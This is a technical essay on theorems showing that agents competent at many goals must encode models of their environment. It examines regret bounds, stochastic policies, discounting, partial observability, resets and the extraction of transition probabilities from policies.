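A tester can avoid part of this problem by reporting regret separately for each transition. Nayebi's proof establishes the bound for each transition and averages across transitions only in the last step, so low average regret on the bets about the reset button is enough to estimate accurately what that button does.

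### Policies that choose at random

Nayebi's theorem already covers stochastic policies. The worst-case theorem can cover them too if the observer learns how likely the agent is to choose each opening and counts the likelier one as the agent's answer. If that opening is wrong, the agent takes it at least half the time, so its regret is at least half that of an agent that always does. Treating the policy as deterministic therefore at most doubles the regret on any of the bets. The original theorem needs a regret below 1, so the method works for stochastic policies with a regret below one half.

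Cifuentes proves a bound with the same restriction that holds up better near the boundary. With m trials the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For the robot and 1,000 presses, this bound is 0.022 at a regret limit of 20%, 0.030 at 40% and 0.044 at 49%. The original bound for a deterministic agent rises only from 0.016 to 0.020 over the same range. Both bounds approach zero as depth increases.

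Cifuentes compares this to the way a randomised test for prime numbers uses simpler mathematics than the best deterministic one, and suggests that random agents may likewise need less understanding of their task. The bounds only weakly support that idea, because they limit what an observer can infer from a random agent's choices, and the agent may know more than the observer can infer.

At a regret limit of one half, L becomes infinite and the guarantee fails, because the limit then allows an agent that chooses between the branches by coin toss. A policy that is always more likely to choose the better branch, even slightly, stays below one half and reveals the median, though the preference may be hard to detect. An observer who can only watch the agent act would need about 10,000 repetitions to be confident that a 51% preference was real, while one who can read the network's output probabilities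 would see it immediately.

If a goal requires winning two nearly certain bets in a row, an agent that tosses a coin for each succeeds only a quarter of the time, which gives a regret of about 0.75. With enough bets in a row, its regret would exceed any limit below 1. This suggests that a regret limit of one half or more on every goal up to a large depth might still force the agent to reveal p, but Cifuentes's theorem does not establish this.

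The two theorems also give different estimates from the same random policy. Suppose the robot has the right figure of 0.3 but opens the wrong way one time in ten on every bet. Cifuentes's estimate uses the last k at which b is at least as likely as a, which the noise does not change. The noise does change Nayebi's sum, which gives 0.34 with 1,000 presses. If the robot instead made a single bad mistake at k = 900 and was otherwise perfect, Nayebi's estimate would barely change, but Cifuentes's would jump to 0.9. Counting the values of k at which b is the more likely opening would get both cases right to within about 0.001.

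## A task set that tests every transition, with no deadlines

A regret limit means little without a specified set of goals. The limit in the 2025 theorem covers every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses far fewer. For each transition, it needs only the bets on that transition, one for each value of k. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 20-trial bets on all 2,000 transitions come to 42,000 goals. Richens and colleagues note that this set is small compared with the full one, and think many other sets of simple tasks would probably work too.

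The set may be small, but it is very different from an ordinary training set. It has to cover every transition, including those nobody has a use for, such as a running machine jamming when the robot sounds the horn. It also makes the agent commit itself before seeing any results. A robot with an ordinary job can press the button, look at the machine and press again. If a failed press leaves the machine jammed, pressing until it starts will eventually succeed for any p above zero. Perfect performance at getting the machine running therefore shows only that p isn't zero.

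Some researchers train agents to follow instructions in the formal language that the proof uses, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying the extraction on them. Such an agent could interpret the bets, but it might not bet well unless its training included bets on counts.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem's error bound has n − 1 in its denominator, so it is useless at depth 1. That could be a weakness of the proof or a fact about the agents, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern the state right after the first action. Any such goal, even one that joins many options with "or", amounts to a set Y of acceptable next states. An optimal agent takes the action most likely to land in Y, so its policy is a list of best actions, one for each starting state and each set Y.

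If all actions have the same effects, every such list is optimal, so an observer who has the list cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1 for any transition. This counterexample relies on ties, but the conclusion holds without them. Any environment can be changed into a second one where a lottery that ignores the action picks the next state 99% of the time, and the original probabilities apply the other 1%. The lottery adds the same amount to every action's chance of reaching Y, so the best action stays the best. An optimal short-sighted agent therefore behaves identically in both environments, even when it strictly prefers one action. Yet the second environment's transition probabilities are all within 0.01 of the lottery's, which can be chosen freely.

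Next-step choices show which action is better, but not how likely anything is. A robot that prefers the button to the horn could be comparing chances of 30% and 10%, or of 0.3% and 0.1%.

### What one reward function reveals

Most reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward function instead of a list of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) worked out exactly how much an optimal policy for a single reward function reveals about the environment. They measure this in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities.

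The agent is deterministic and has no memory, so its policy picks one of M actions in each of N states, which gives M^N possible policies. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. By this symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Environments with ties for the best policy have zero volume. If an observer starts by treating all environments as equally likely, learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of M^N, which is N log₂M bits of information.

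With 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion policies, so the optimal one carries about 46 bits. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, each with 19 free probabilities because all 20 must sum to 1. That makes 1,900 free probabilities. Spread evenly across them, 46 bits would narrow the range of each by less than 2%.

The figure is the same for every discount rate, for rewards averaged over time and for any fixed number of steps, including a single step as long as the agent might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem on short-sighted agents because the 46 bits concern comparisons. Learning that the button beats the horn rules out many pairs of probabilities without ruling out any value for either one alone.

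A real observer would usually learn less. Someone who already thinks a button is more likely than a horn to start a machine learns little from watching a robot choose the button. The result also requires the best action in every state, including states the agent rarely visits, where a trained agent has little reason to get it right. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies as an open problem, but no deterministic policy without memory, near-optimal or not, can carry more than 46 bits here, because only 95 trillion such policies exist.

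That ceiling sets a minimum on the number of reward functions. Suppose the observer sees an optimal policy for each of K reward functions and wants every transition probability to within ε. There are at most M^(KN) combinations of policies, so the observer can produce at most that many different estimates. Each estimate is good enough for the environments within ε of it, which fit in a box of volume (2ε)^(NM(N−1)). The space of all environments has a volume of (1/(N − 1)!)^(NM), and the boxes have to cover it. Taking logarithms gives

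K ≥ (M / log₂M) × [ (N − 1) log₂(1/(2ε)) − log₂((N − 1)!) ].

For 20 states and 5 actions, the minimum number of reward functions is 14 for an accuracy of 0.05, 109 for 0.01 and 245 for 0.001. The argument gives no minimum for an accuracy of 0.1, because the probabilities average 0.05 and most are within 0.1 of a uniform guess anyway.

The number needed could be much higher, because similar rewards lead to similar policies, and a second similar policy tells the observer little new. No number is enough for a guarantee that covers every environment. If all actions have the same effects, every policy is optimal for every reward that depends only on states, so the observer can never rule out such an environment. Harwood and colleagues can ignore this case because it has zero probability in their calculation. The 2025 proof avoids the problem by making the first action part of the goal, so the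 agent's choice matters even when all actions have the same effects.

The proof's bets are fairly efficient if judged only by information. Finding all 1,900 probabilities to within 0.01 takes at least about 5,050 bits. With 100-trial bets and a binary search, an observer needs seven answers from an optimal agent for each probability, or 13,300 in total.

An observer who can read the agent's value estimates needs fewer reward functions. A value estimate is the total discounted reward that the agent expects after taking an action in a state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that this number must equal the reward at the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there, averaged over the possible next states according to their transition probabilities. Each reward function gives one linear equation in the unknown probabilities.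 Twenty sufficiently varied reward functions determine the probabilities in a 20-state environment if the values are exact, and in a deterministic environment one is generally enough. In tests on a grid of four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered almost perfect models from one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be teleported. The method needs access to the agent's value estimates, and some agents have only a policy.

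### Goals with only two alternatives

Cifuentes shrinks the set of goals by allowing only those with two alternatives, such as the bets on unbroken runs. An optimal agent prefers r successes in a row to s failures in a row when p^r is at least (1 − p)^s, which is the same as

r/s ≤ α, where α = log(1 − p) / log p.

Suppose p is at most one half (otherwise the two outcomes swap roles). Fixing s at n and raising r from 0 to n narrows α to an interval of width 1/n. Because α increases with p, this also gives an interval for p, which is only about 0.5/n wide at p = 0.3.

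Rare transitions are harder to estimate because a small change in α corresponds to a larger change in p. This change can be larger by a factor of up to 2 ln(n + 1), which is why the error bound, of order (log n)/n, includes a logarithm. If p is so small that the agent prefers n failures in a row to a single success, the observer estimates p as zero, and the error is again at most of order (log n)/n.

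Regret below one half barely affects the estimate. Each extra success multiplies the chance of the whole run by p, so at p = 0.3, requiring one more success cuts that chance by 70%. An agent with regret of up to 40% can therefore choose wrongly for at most one value of r. In long bets on tails, by contrast, the same regret allows mistakes at many neighbouring values of k.

Cifuentes's bound shrinks faster than the general bound as n grows, but it is tighter only when n is large. For p = 0.3 and an optimal agent, it is about 0.092 at n = 100, twice the general bound of 0.046, and it becomes the tighter of the two at about 900 trials.

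Limiting each goal to two sequences of sub-goals makes the goal set far smaller. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 state-action pairs, and a sub-goal can accept any set of them, so there are roughly 2^(100n) sequences of n sub-goals. A general goal can join any collection of these sequences with "or", which gives about 2^(2^(100n)) goals. Allowing only two sequences leaves about 2^(200n). At a depth of n = 41, that number has almost 2,500 digits. For the full set, the number of digits would itself take more than 1,200 digits to write.

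Nobody could train or test an agent on either set. The reduction makes the theorem's assumption much weaker in theory, but both proofs use only about n bets for each transition, so the main practical gain is that each bet is short enough to write down.

### Models of part of the world

Ordinary training covers some transitions thoroughly and others not at all. A robot trained only to restart jammed machines doesn't need to know what happens when it sprays paint on the floor. Changing the effects of spraying paint wouldn't change the best way to restart a machine, unless spraying paint became a better method than pressing the button. The robot's behaviour therefore shows at most that spraying paint isn't worth doing.

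*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* proves that such an agent must still model part of its world. An intent is the result an action should have in a given state, such as the orange block ending up in the gripper. A state and an action afford the intent if the real result is close enough to the intended one. Picking up the block is an affordance when the gripper is beside it, but not when the gripper is across the room. The theorem shows that an agent competent at tasks built from its affordances encodes a model of those state-action pairs, but it does not cover other pairs.

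The guarantee is probabilistic. Let q be the chance that the agent's regret on a task exceeds a limit ζ, where regret is now the plain difference between the best success probability and the agent's. The chance that the model's error on an afforded pair exceeds φ + ε is at most

ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)).

With n = 100, a regret limit of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, φ is 0.055, and the error is below about 0.105 with 97% probability.

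The result narrows the range of transitions but doesn't make the tasks more ordinary. For each afforded pair, the agent still has to do well on bets about how often an outcome will occur, and stacking blocks doesn't involve such bets. The proof also assumes that failing at one task makes failure at another no more likely. A robot that mistakes a probability of 0.3 for 0.35 violates this badly. In bets on 1,000 presses, it gets 50 of 1,001 wrong, all consecutive. If those failures were independent, the formula would give a chance of less than one in ten billion that the error exceeds 0.048, yet the robot's error is 0.05.

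The experiments in the same paper test whether partial models help with planning, not whether a model can be extracted from a policy. In a simulated three-block task, a planner that used a language model to predict the results of every possible action found no reward within its budget of four simulations. A planner that considered only afforded actions needed an average of 2.75 simulations. Both results are averaged over four runs.

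Lu and colleagues looked more directly at the difference between known and unknown parts of an environment, in a maze with 625 states. They identified the transitions on which an agent's bets stayed within a 10% regret limit at a depth setting of 100. They put a key and a door at transitions that passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by near-optimal routes, but it often went in circles on the way to the pen and paper. Their procedure needs the true transition probabilities, or good estimates, to decide which transitions pass, so it works for auditing an agent in a simulator but not for discovering how an unknown environment works.

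Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, the same behaviour would count as good in another environment with different transition probabilities. An observer who wrongly assumed that the agent was competent could end up with a model of that environment instead of the actual one.

### Discounting and deadlines

In the 2025 proof, it doesn't matter how long the robot takes to get back to the jammed machine, but reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly below 1.

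Suppose the robot is back at the jammed machine T₁ steps after a successful press and T₀ steps after a failed one, and the goal ends with the last return. One particular order of r successes and m − r failures has a probability of p^r × (1 − p)^(m − r) and takes rT₁ + (m − r)T₀ steps. Its discounted value is therefore

(pγ^T₁)^r × ((1 − p)γ^T₀)^(m − r).

This looks like a term of the binomial distribution, except that the two quantities in brackets no longer add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum fixes that. The division changes the value of every order by the same factor, so it has no effect on which branch is better. An optimal discounted agent thus bets exactly as an undiscounted agent would if the transition probability were

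p̃ = pγ^T₁ / (pγ^T₁ + (1 − p)γ^T₀).

The switch point gives p̃, not p. With p = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, p̃ is about 0.41 if a failed press trips a breaker 50 steps away and a machine that starts jams again one step later. It is about 0.21 if a failed press instead leaves the machine jammed and a successful one keeps it running for 50 steps.

| Discount γ | Steps after a success, T₁ | Steps after a failure, T₀ | What the switch reveals when p = 0.3 |
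|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | any | any | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 50 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 50 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 501 | 0.98 |

Discounting multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by γ^(T₁ − T₀). The error therefore shrinks smoothly to zero as γ approaches 1 or the two return times approach each other. Greater depth doesn't reduce it, because more trials only make the estimate of p̃ more precise. (If the return times are random, the average of γ^T replaces γ^T.) Harwood and colleagues' figure of 46 bits doesn't depend on γ, so for their agents discounting changes what the policy gives information about, but not how much information it gives.

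More bets of the same kind cannot correct the error, because an environment with p = 0.41 and equal return times would produce the same choices as the one with the breaker. An observer who knows γ and both return times can calculate the correction, but the return times depend on other transition probabilities that the observer may not know yet.

The observer can also remove the distortion with less knowledge by changing the goals. The goal language allows sub-goals that any state satisfies at the next step, so each one takes exactly one step. If 60 of these follow every press, the robot has time to return after either outcome and wait. Every trial then takes equally long, so the discount is the same for both branches and the observer can again work out p from the switch. The observer needs only an upper limit on the return times, but the robot must have somewhere to wait and must do well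 on goals about 30 times as deep.

Such long goals are worth almost nothing to an agent that discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.99, even the original 20-press bet with the breaker is worth at most 0.14% of an immediate reward, and the padded version is worth a few millionths. Training would hardly penalise an agent for getting these goals wrong.

Discounting causes less trouble for an observer who reads value estimates, because the equation that Letcher and colleagues solve already includes γ. It can even help the observer distinguish states near the goal from those far away. In a deterministic maze with one goal, the best value of a state is γ^d, where d is the distance to the goal. Without discounting, every state that can reach the goal would have the same value.

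A hard deadline has no effect if it is long enough, but a shorter one can make an agent's choices a poor guide to the button's success probability, p. In the breaker example, 20 presses with r successes take 1,000 − 49r steps. With 1,000 steps or more, the robot always finishes, and an optimal agent switches at k = 6 as before. With 700 steps, the robot finishes only if at least seven presses succeed. An optimal agent then switches at k = 8, which suggests a probability of 0.40. With 500 steps, the robot needs at least 11 successes, and an optimal agent switches at k = 11. But it would do the same for any p from just above zero to 0.4, so its choices no longer distinguish a button that hardly ever works from one that works 40% of the time.

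### How this compares with current agents

The non-profit METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete as a time horizon. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to that time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate, generally 50% or 80%. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

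A task can have a long horizon without the large goal depth of the theorem's bets. A week of programming may take thousands of actions, but it rarely requires an agent to bet on the outcome of one action repeated many times. A coding agent can also run a command, read the error and try again, so it doesn't have to know in advance how often the command fails. Long tasks do require some knowledge when mistakes are permanent. If 1,000 steps all have to work the first time, an agent needs a failure rate of no more than about 0.07% per step to succeed half the time.

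The tasks also come from a fairly narrow range. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports stronger results in coding than in work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so training favours such tasks. In January, METR (2026) noted that the trend in time horizons depends somewhat on which tasks the suite contains.

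OpenAI's internal figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, put agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. Agents that had learned good models of only some parts of their environment would produce this uneven pattern, but so would agents that plan badly in some areas, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from success rates alone.

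Evaluators could get closer to the theorem's conditions by adding bets to their tasks. Before a coding agent runs anything, they could have it bet on whether an unreliable test will fail more than five times in the next 20 runs, and reward it if it is right. Varying that threshold would show what failure rate the agent was acting on.

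## Full observation of the environment's state

In the 2025 proof, the agent always knows exactly which state its environment is in, but few real agents do. A robot's camera doesn't show the inside of a gearbox, and a poker player can't see the other hands. A language-model agent sees the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run, but not the rest of the computer or what its user has in mind. Researchers model such situations as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The state still changes according to transition probabilities, but the agent receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the state. Richens and colleagues list the assumption of full observation as a limitation of their theorem, because it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables without it.

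An obvious repair is to treat the agent's whole history of observations and actions as the state. The agent can see all of its history, and the probabilities for the next observation depend only on that history and the next action. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) uses this standard construction. But the 2025 proof that capable agents must model their world requires many trials from the same state, and the agent can never return to a state when its history only gets longer.

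### A machine with a hidden fault

Suppose either a worn gear or a loose belt has jammed the machine. The two causes are equally likely, and the robot can't see which it is. The reset button works 10% of the time with a worn gear and 50% of the time with a loose belt, so the first press has a 30% chance of working.

If every press jolted the parts so that either fault was equally likely at the next press, the presses would be independent. From the bets on counts, the observer would then get a probability of 0.3, which is correct for the button overall, although neither fault has that probability on its own.

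A permanent fault causes more trouble. In 1,000 presses, the machine will start either about 100 times or about 500 times, with equal odds, so "at most k starts" has an almost even chance for every k in between. An agent with a regret limit of 0.1% can switch sides anywhere from roughly k = 130 to k = 450, which puts the estimate anywhere from 0.13 to 0.45. With 20 presses and a looser limit of 10%, the agent has to switch between k = 4 and k = 6, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.3. Greater depth makes the estimate less precise here, although it made the estimate more precise when the agent could see the state.

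According to Nayebi, the direct proof fails when the agent observes only part of the state, because the probabilities of the two branches become mixtures over all the hidden states that fit the observation. The agent's choice then no longer isolates a single transition probability.

### Goals about states the agent cannot see

Cifuentes avoids the problem by still defining goals in terms of the true states, even though the agent sees only observations. For example, one branch of a goal might require the robot to press reset now and then, and the machine to start on at most k of 20 presses made while its gear is worn. The robot can't tell which presses count, and it may achieve the goal without finding out.

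The proof needs the best achievable chance of success on each branch. A blind agent can't do better than one that sees everything, so the binomial formula from the original proof is still an upper limit. Cifuentes shows that a blind agent can reach this limit by choosing its first action deliberately and every later action at random. In a finite communicating environment, random actions eventually lead back to every state, as often as necessary. Each time the agent is in state s and takes action a, the next state is s' with probability p, regardless of how the agent got there. The number of successes in the first 20 such trials is therefore binomial, as in the original proof. The error bound for stochastic policies also carries over unchanged, including its condition that regret is below one half.

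Randomness matters here because an agent that can't tell two states apart may need to act differently in them. In one of Cifuentes's examples, two states look identical, and reaching a third takes action a in one and action b in the other. A deterministic agent without memory always does the same thing in both and never arrives. An agent that picks at random gets there with certainty. (So would an agent that remembered what it had just tried.)

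The theorem is correct, but its assumption is very hard to meet. An agent that sees nothing can't learn from its own experience how often a worn gear lets the machine start. It could learn this only if its training used information the agent didn't have, such as a reward computed by a simulator from the hidden state. Random wandering can also be very slow. If returning to s takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, a random agent needs about two million steps for each return. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if optimality also depended on speed.

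Cifuentes says that when goals are about observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. If every state produces the same observation, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the policy. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

### Two machines that no robot could tell apart

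The failure can also occur when the agent sees part of the environment's state. For example, two machines can look the same from outside but work differently inside. In the simple machine, every press of the reset button has a 30% chance of working. The other machine has a hidden catch, and a press always works if the catch is set and never works if it isn't. The catch has a 30% chance of being set whenever the machine jams and after every failed press.

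A robot facing either machine will see 30% of its presses succeed, in no pattern, and sounding the horn, waiting or changing the rhythm of its presses makes no difference. Every sequence of actions and observations has the same probability with both machines, so any policy does equally well on both at every goal about observations. Yet the chance that a press works is 0.3 in one machine and either 0 or 1 in the other. The theorem fails for these hidden transition probabilities, because perfect performance on every observable goal doesn't even show whether the button's effect is random.

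Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, found the same limit when they tried to learn hidden systems, such as locking mechanisms, from long records of random actions. They constructed two POMDPs with different transitions that give the same observations under any sequence of actions. Their method therefore groups hidden states that produce the same observations and recovers the probabilities of moving between groups. The grouping uses only actions that keep different hidden situations distinguishable. In some systems every group contains a single state and the method recovers everything, as in a standard puzzle where an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger.

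Hidden dynamics can thus sometimes be recovered. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, give conditions under which a model that fits one long record nearly as well as the truth must have nearly the right transition probabilities, though it may label the states differently. For systems with no more hidden states than observations, the conditions require that different beliefs about the hidden state always lead to different predictions of what the agent will see. The data must also come from a policy that keeps trying every action, and the system must keep visiting every state. Where such conditions hold, an agent whose choices revealed all the observation probabilities would, in principle, also reveal the hidden dynamics. The machine with the catch does not meet these conditions, because the robot sees the same jammed machine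 whether or not the catch is set.

### Bets about future observations

Nayebi states the bets in terms of observations because the agent and the observer share nothing else. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success, such as "press five times and see at least one start". The agent reports its bet on success or failure before the actions begin, and the report doesn't affect the environment. The predictive state is the list of success probabilities for all the tests, given the history so far.

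Nayebi first shows, by the same argument as in the fully observed case, that an agent with low average regret must pick the likelier side in most bets where one side is much more likely. Suppose the agent's average regret is 2%, and in half of the bets one side has at least a 75% chance. On those bets, the agent picks the less likely side at most 6% of the time. The tests have to include some that will probably succeed and some that will probably fail, or an agent could do well by always giving the same answer.

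Single bets can show which outcome is likelier, but Nayebi proves that they aren't enough to determine its probability. The counterexample amounts to a machine with one light, which turns either green or red when someone switches the machine on and stays that colour forever, whatever anyone does. In one world it turns green with probability 0.6, and in another with probability 0.9. Before the light comes on, any test about future colours succeeds either always, never, only if the light is green or only if it is red. Green is likelier than red in both worlds, so the best bet is the same. An optimal agent therefore answers every possible test identically in both worlds, and an observer can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.9.

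The original proof avoided this problem by counting repeated trials. But the light's colour is drawn only once, so watching it for longer gives no more information.

Nayebi's solution is to have the agent compare each test with a lottery. The agent can win either if the test succeeds or if a lottery with a known chance λ pays out. The observer repeats the question with K lotteries, whose chances are (k − ½)/K for k from 1 to K. The estimate p̂ is the share of these questions in which the agent prefers the test. (For a stochastic policy, it is the average probability of preferring the test.) If δ̄ is the average regret over all the tests, histories and lotteries, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

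2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With K = 10, the lotteries have winning chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the first world, an optimal agent prefers a bet on green to the six lotteries up to 0.55, which gives an estimate of 0.6. In the second world, it prefers green to the nine lotteries up to 0.85, which gives an estimate of 0.9. These ten comparisons are enough to tell the two worlds apart, which is impossible with any number of single bets.

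An imperfect agent makes the guarantee weaker. With K = 10, the formula gives these limits:

| Average regret | Limit on mean squared error | Corresponding typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.0045 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.1025 | 0.32 |

At 5% regret, the guarantee is no better than guessing one half every time, which would have a typical error of 0.29 if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding lotteries barely helps. Even with K = 100, the typical error at 1% regret is 0.14.

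An agent can have low regret even when its probabilities are well off, so the weakness is not just the result of a loose proof. Suppose an agent in the first world acts as if green had a chance of 0.8 instead of 0.6. It makes only two mistakes, preferring green to the lotteries at 0.65 and 0.75. In those two choices it falls short of what it could have achieved by 8% and 20%, so its average regret over the ten questions is only 2.8%. At that level of regret, the formula allows a typical error of 0.24, and the agent's actual error is 0.2. Regret stays low because a slightly wrong probability leads to mistakes only where the two options are almost equally good. The guaranteed error still falls smoothly to zero as regret does, but once there are enough lotteries, regret must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the guaranteed error. In Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments, halving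 the regret was enough once the goals were very deep.

So far the observer has only a list of probabilities, each of which took K questions. A simulator would also need rules for updating the list after each action and observation. Nayebi shows how to recover these rules when a finite number of core tests determines all the others and every update is linear. The guarantee requires very low regret even in tiny systems. The machine with a permanent hidden fault needs only two core tests, one of which always succeeds. But if the observer compares the agent's answers after five failed presses with its answers after one successful press, then with two actions and two possible observations, the guarantee starts to apply only when average regret is below about 0.03%.

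### What the agent has to remember

When part of the state is hidden, the current observation isn't enough to choose well. Suppose the robot has pressed reset five times on the machine with a permanent fault and now sees that the machine is jammed. If all five presses failed, the probability that the fault is a worn gear is 95%, and the chance of at least three starts in the next ten presses is 11%. If two of the first four presses worked and the fifth failed, the chance of at least three starts is 78%.

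A robot that remembered only the current view would have to bet the same way in both cases. Its average regret over the two would be at least 36% however it bet, even by tossing a coin. Nayebi proves the general version. If an agent's memory is the same after two histories, and some test succeeds with probability at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other, the agent's average regret on that pair is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). An agent with low regret on such pairs must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the histories in each pair.

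But this requirement is modest. A single bit recording whether the machine has ever started is enough for the robot to get both bets right. It doesn't need to store the probability of a worn gear, or to have any notion of gears. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither stores more than the confident bets require, their memories must divide the tested histories in the same way, though they may encode the division differently. Agents that store extra information needn't agree on anything beyond the distinctions those bets require.

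A language-model agent's memory is usually a transcript, which keeps everything until it grows too long and has to be summarized. If the summary leaves out that two presses worked, the agent has the same problem as the forgetful robot. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many designs built on language models, accurate prediction doesn't show that the history was summarized well. A model that can still read the raw transcript may predict well even if its summary is poor. This is compatible with Nayebi's theorem, which concerns everything the policy can draw on, including that transcript.

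### Starting again from the beginning

Resets make repetition possible again. If someone can restart the machine with the light, and each restart draws a new colour, the observer can ask the agent whether 20 restarts will produce more than k green lights. The value of k at which the agent changes its answer then reveals 0.6 or 0.9, as in the original proof.

Goyal and Yadav extend the 2025 theorem to partially observed environments in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (ICML 2026). They assume that the environment returns to its starting conditions after each episode, so an observer can regenerate a history and probe the agent from it repeatedly. They show that any agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of how its observations unfold. Like Nayebi's theorems, this result applies to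 observations and not to the hidden states behind them.

Regenerating a history exactly can take a very long time. On the machine with a permanent fault, one particular sequence of ten starts and ten failures comes up about once in two million episodes of 20 presses. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that leave nearly the same belief about the hidden state, where a belief is a probability for each possible state. This adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. On the same machine, any 20 presses with eight or more starts make a loose belt at least 99.7% likely, so all such histories leave nearly the same belief, and they come up in more than two episodes out of five.

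Simulators usually provide resets, which Jiang calls a fundamental but often overlooked capability. A simulator can reset in two ways, and only one suits this purpose. It can load a saved copy of its full internal state, including the hidden part. If an observer saved the machine with the light just after the colour was fixed but before the light came on, and then loaded that copy 20 times, the result would be 20 greens or 20 reds. Every run would start from the same hidden state, but the agent's bet should reflect all the hidden states that its history leaves open. Jiang similarly notes that agents trained with saved copies may come to depend on information that they won't have later. The correct reset draws a new hidden state according to the probability of each one given the history. An exact method is to rerun the simulator and discard every run whose observations differ from the history,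 but the computation required grows exponentially with the history's length.

Real systems can't load hidden states, because nobody has recorded them. Some jobs still let them restart from the beginning. A coding agent that begins each task in a fresh copy of a software environment has episodic resets even in deployment. An agent that negotiates with a customer or repairs a worn machine does not, because neither the customer's memory nor the machine's wear can be reset.

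The lack of resets also makes it harder to check the theorems' assumptions. To measure regret, a tester needs to know the best achievable chance of success after a given history. If that history occurs only once, the tester sees whether a bet won or lost but not its chance of winning. Nayebi's lottery method doesn't need resets, since anyone with a copy of a software agent can give it the same history again and vary the lottery. But without resets or a good independent model of the environment, the tester can't confirm that the agent's regret is low enough to trust its responses.

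### The model depends on the questions

What survives hidden state is a guarantee about predicting observations, and it covers only the predictions that the tests ask for.

The choice of tests can greatly change the size of the required model. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example with a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin again, the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. The longer the agent leaves the coin alone, the more evidence it collects, so there are infinitely many predictive states. Baltieri and colleagues then add a simple controller that never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row. If a model has to cover only the futures this controller can produce, five states are enough, plus one more that stands for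 every question about actions the controller would never take. An evaluator who tested the controller only on its usual behaviour would have no grounds for concluding that it could predict the results of anything else.

This also limits what an engineer could do with an extracted model. Shaw and colleagues point out that a predictive state has no explicit hidden states, so an engineer can't use it directly to plan for a new goal that refers to a hidden state. This is why they wanted full transition probabilities. An engineer could use the robot's predictive state to check whether a plan will make a temperature sensor read above 80 degrees. To check whether the plan will wear out the gear, the engineer would need an observation that depends on the wear and that the agent was good at predicting.

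## A finite world in which every state can be revisited

Even for an agent that sees everything, the 2025 proof requires that the world have a finite number of states and that the agent can return to each one. These conditions let the agent repeat a trial as many times as a bet requires. A very large world can meet both conditions, but the theorem may then guarantee nothing useful about individual transitions. The proof fails if states are continuous or some events are irreversible.

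### Transitions too rare to matter

Suppose a model says that a certain transition never happens. Its error is then p, the transition's real probability, and it satisfies the theorem's bound if

p ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Squaring both sides and dividing by p(1 − p) gives p/(1 − p) ≤ 2/((n − 1)(1 − δ)). For small p, the left-hand side is close to p. A model that sets the probability to zero therefore satisfies the bound whenever p is below roughly 2/((n − 1)(1 − δ)), which is 0.04 for a depth of 101 and a regret limit of 0.5.

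The loose bound explains only part of this. With 50 trials and a regret limit of 0.5, an agent can act as if the transition never happens, always betting on "at most k" occurrences, and stay within the limit for every transition probability p up to about 0.022.

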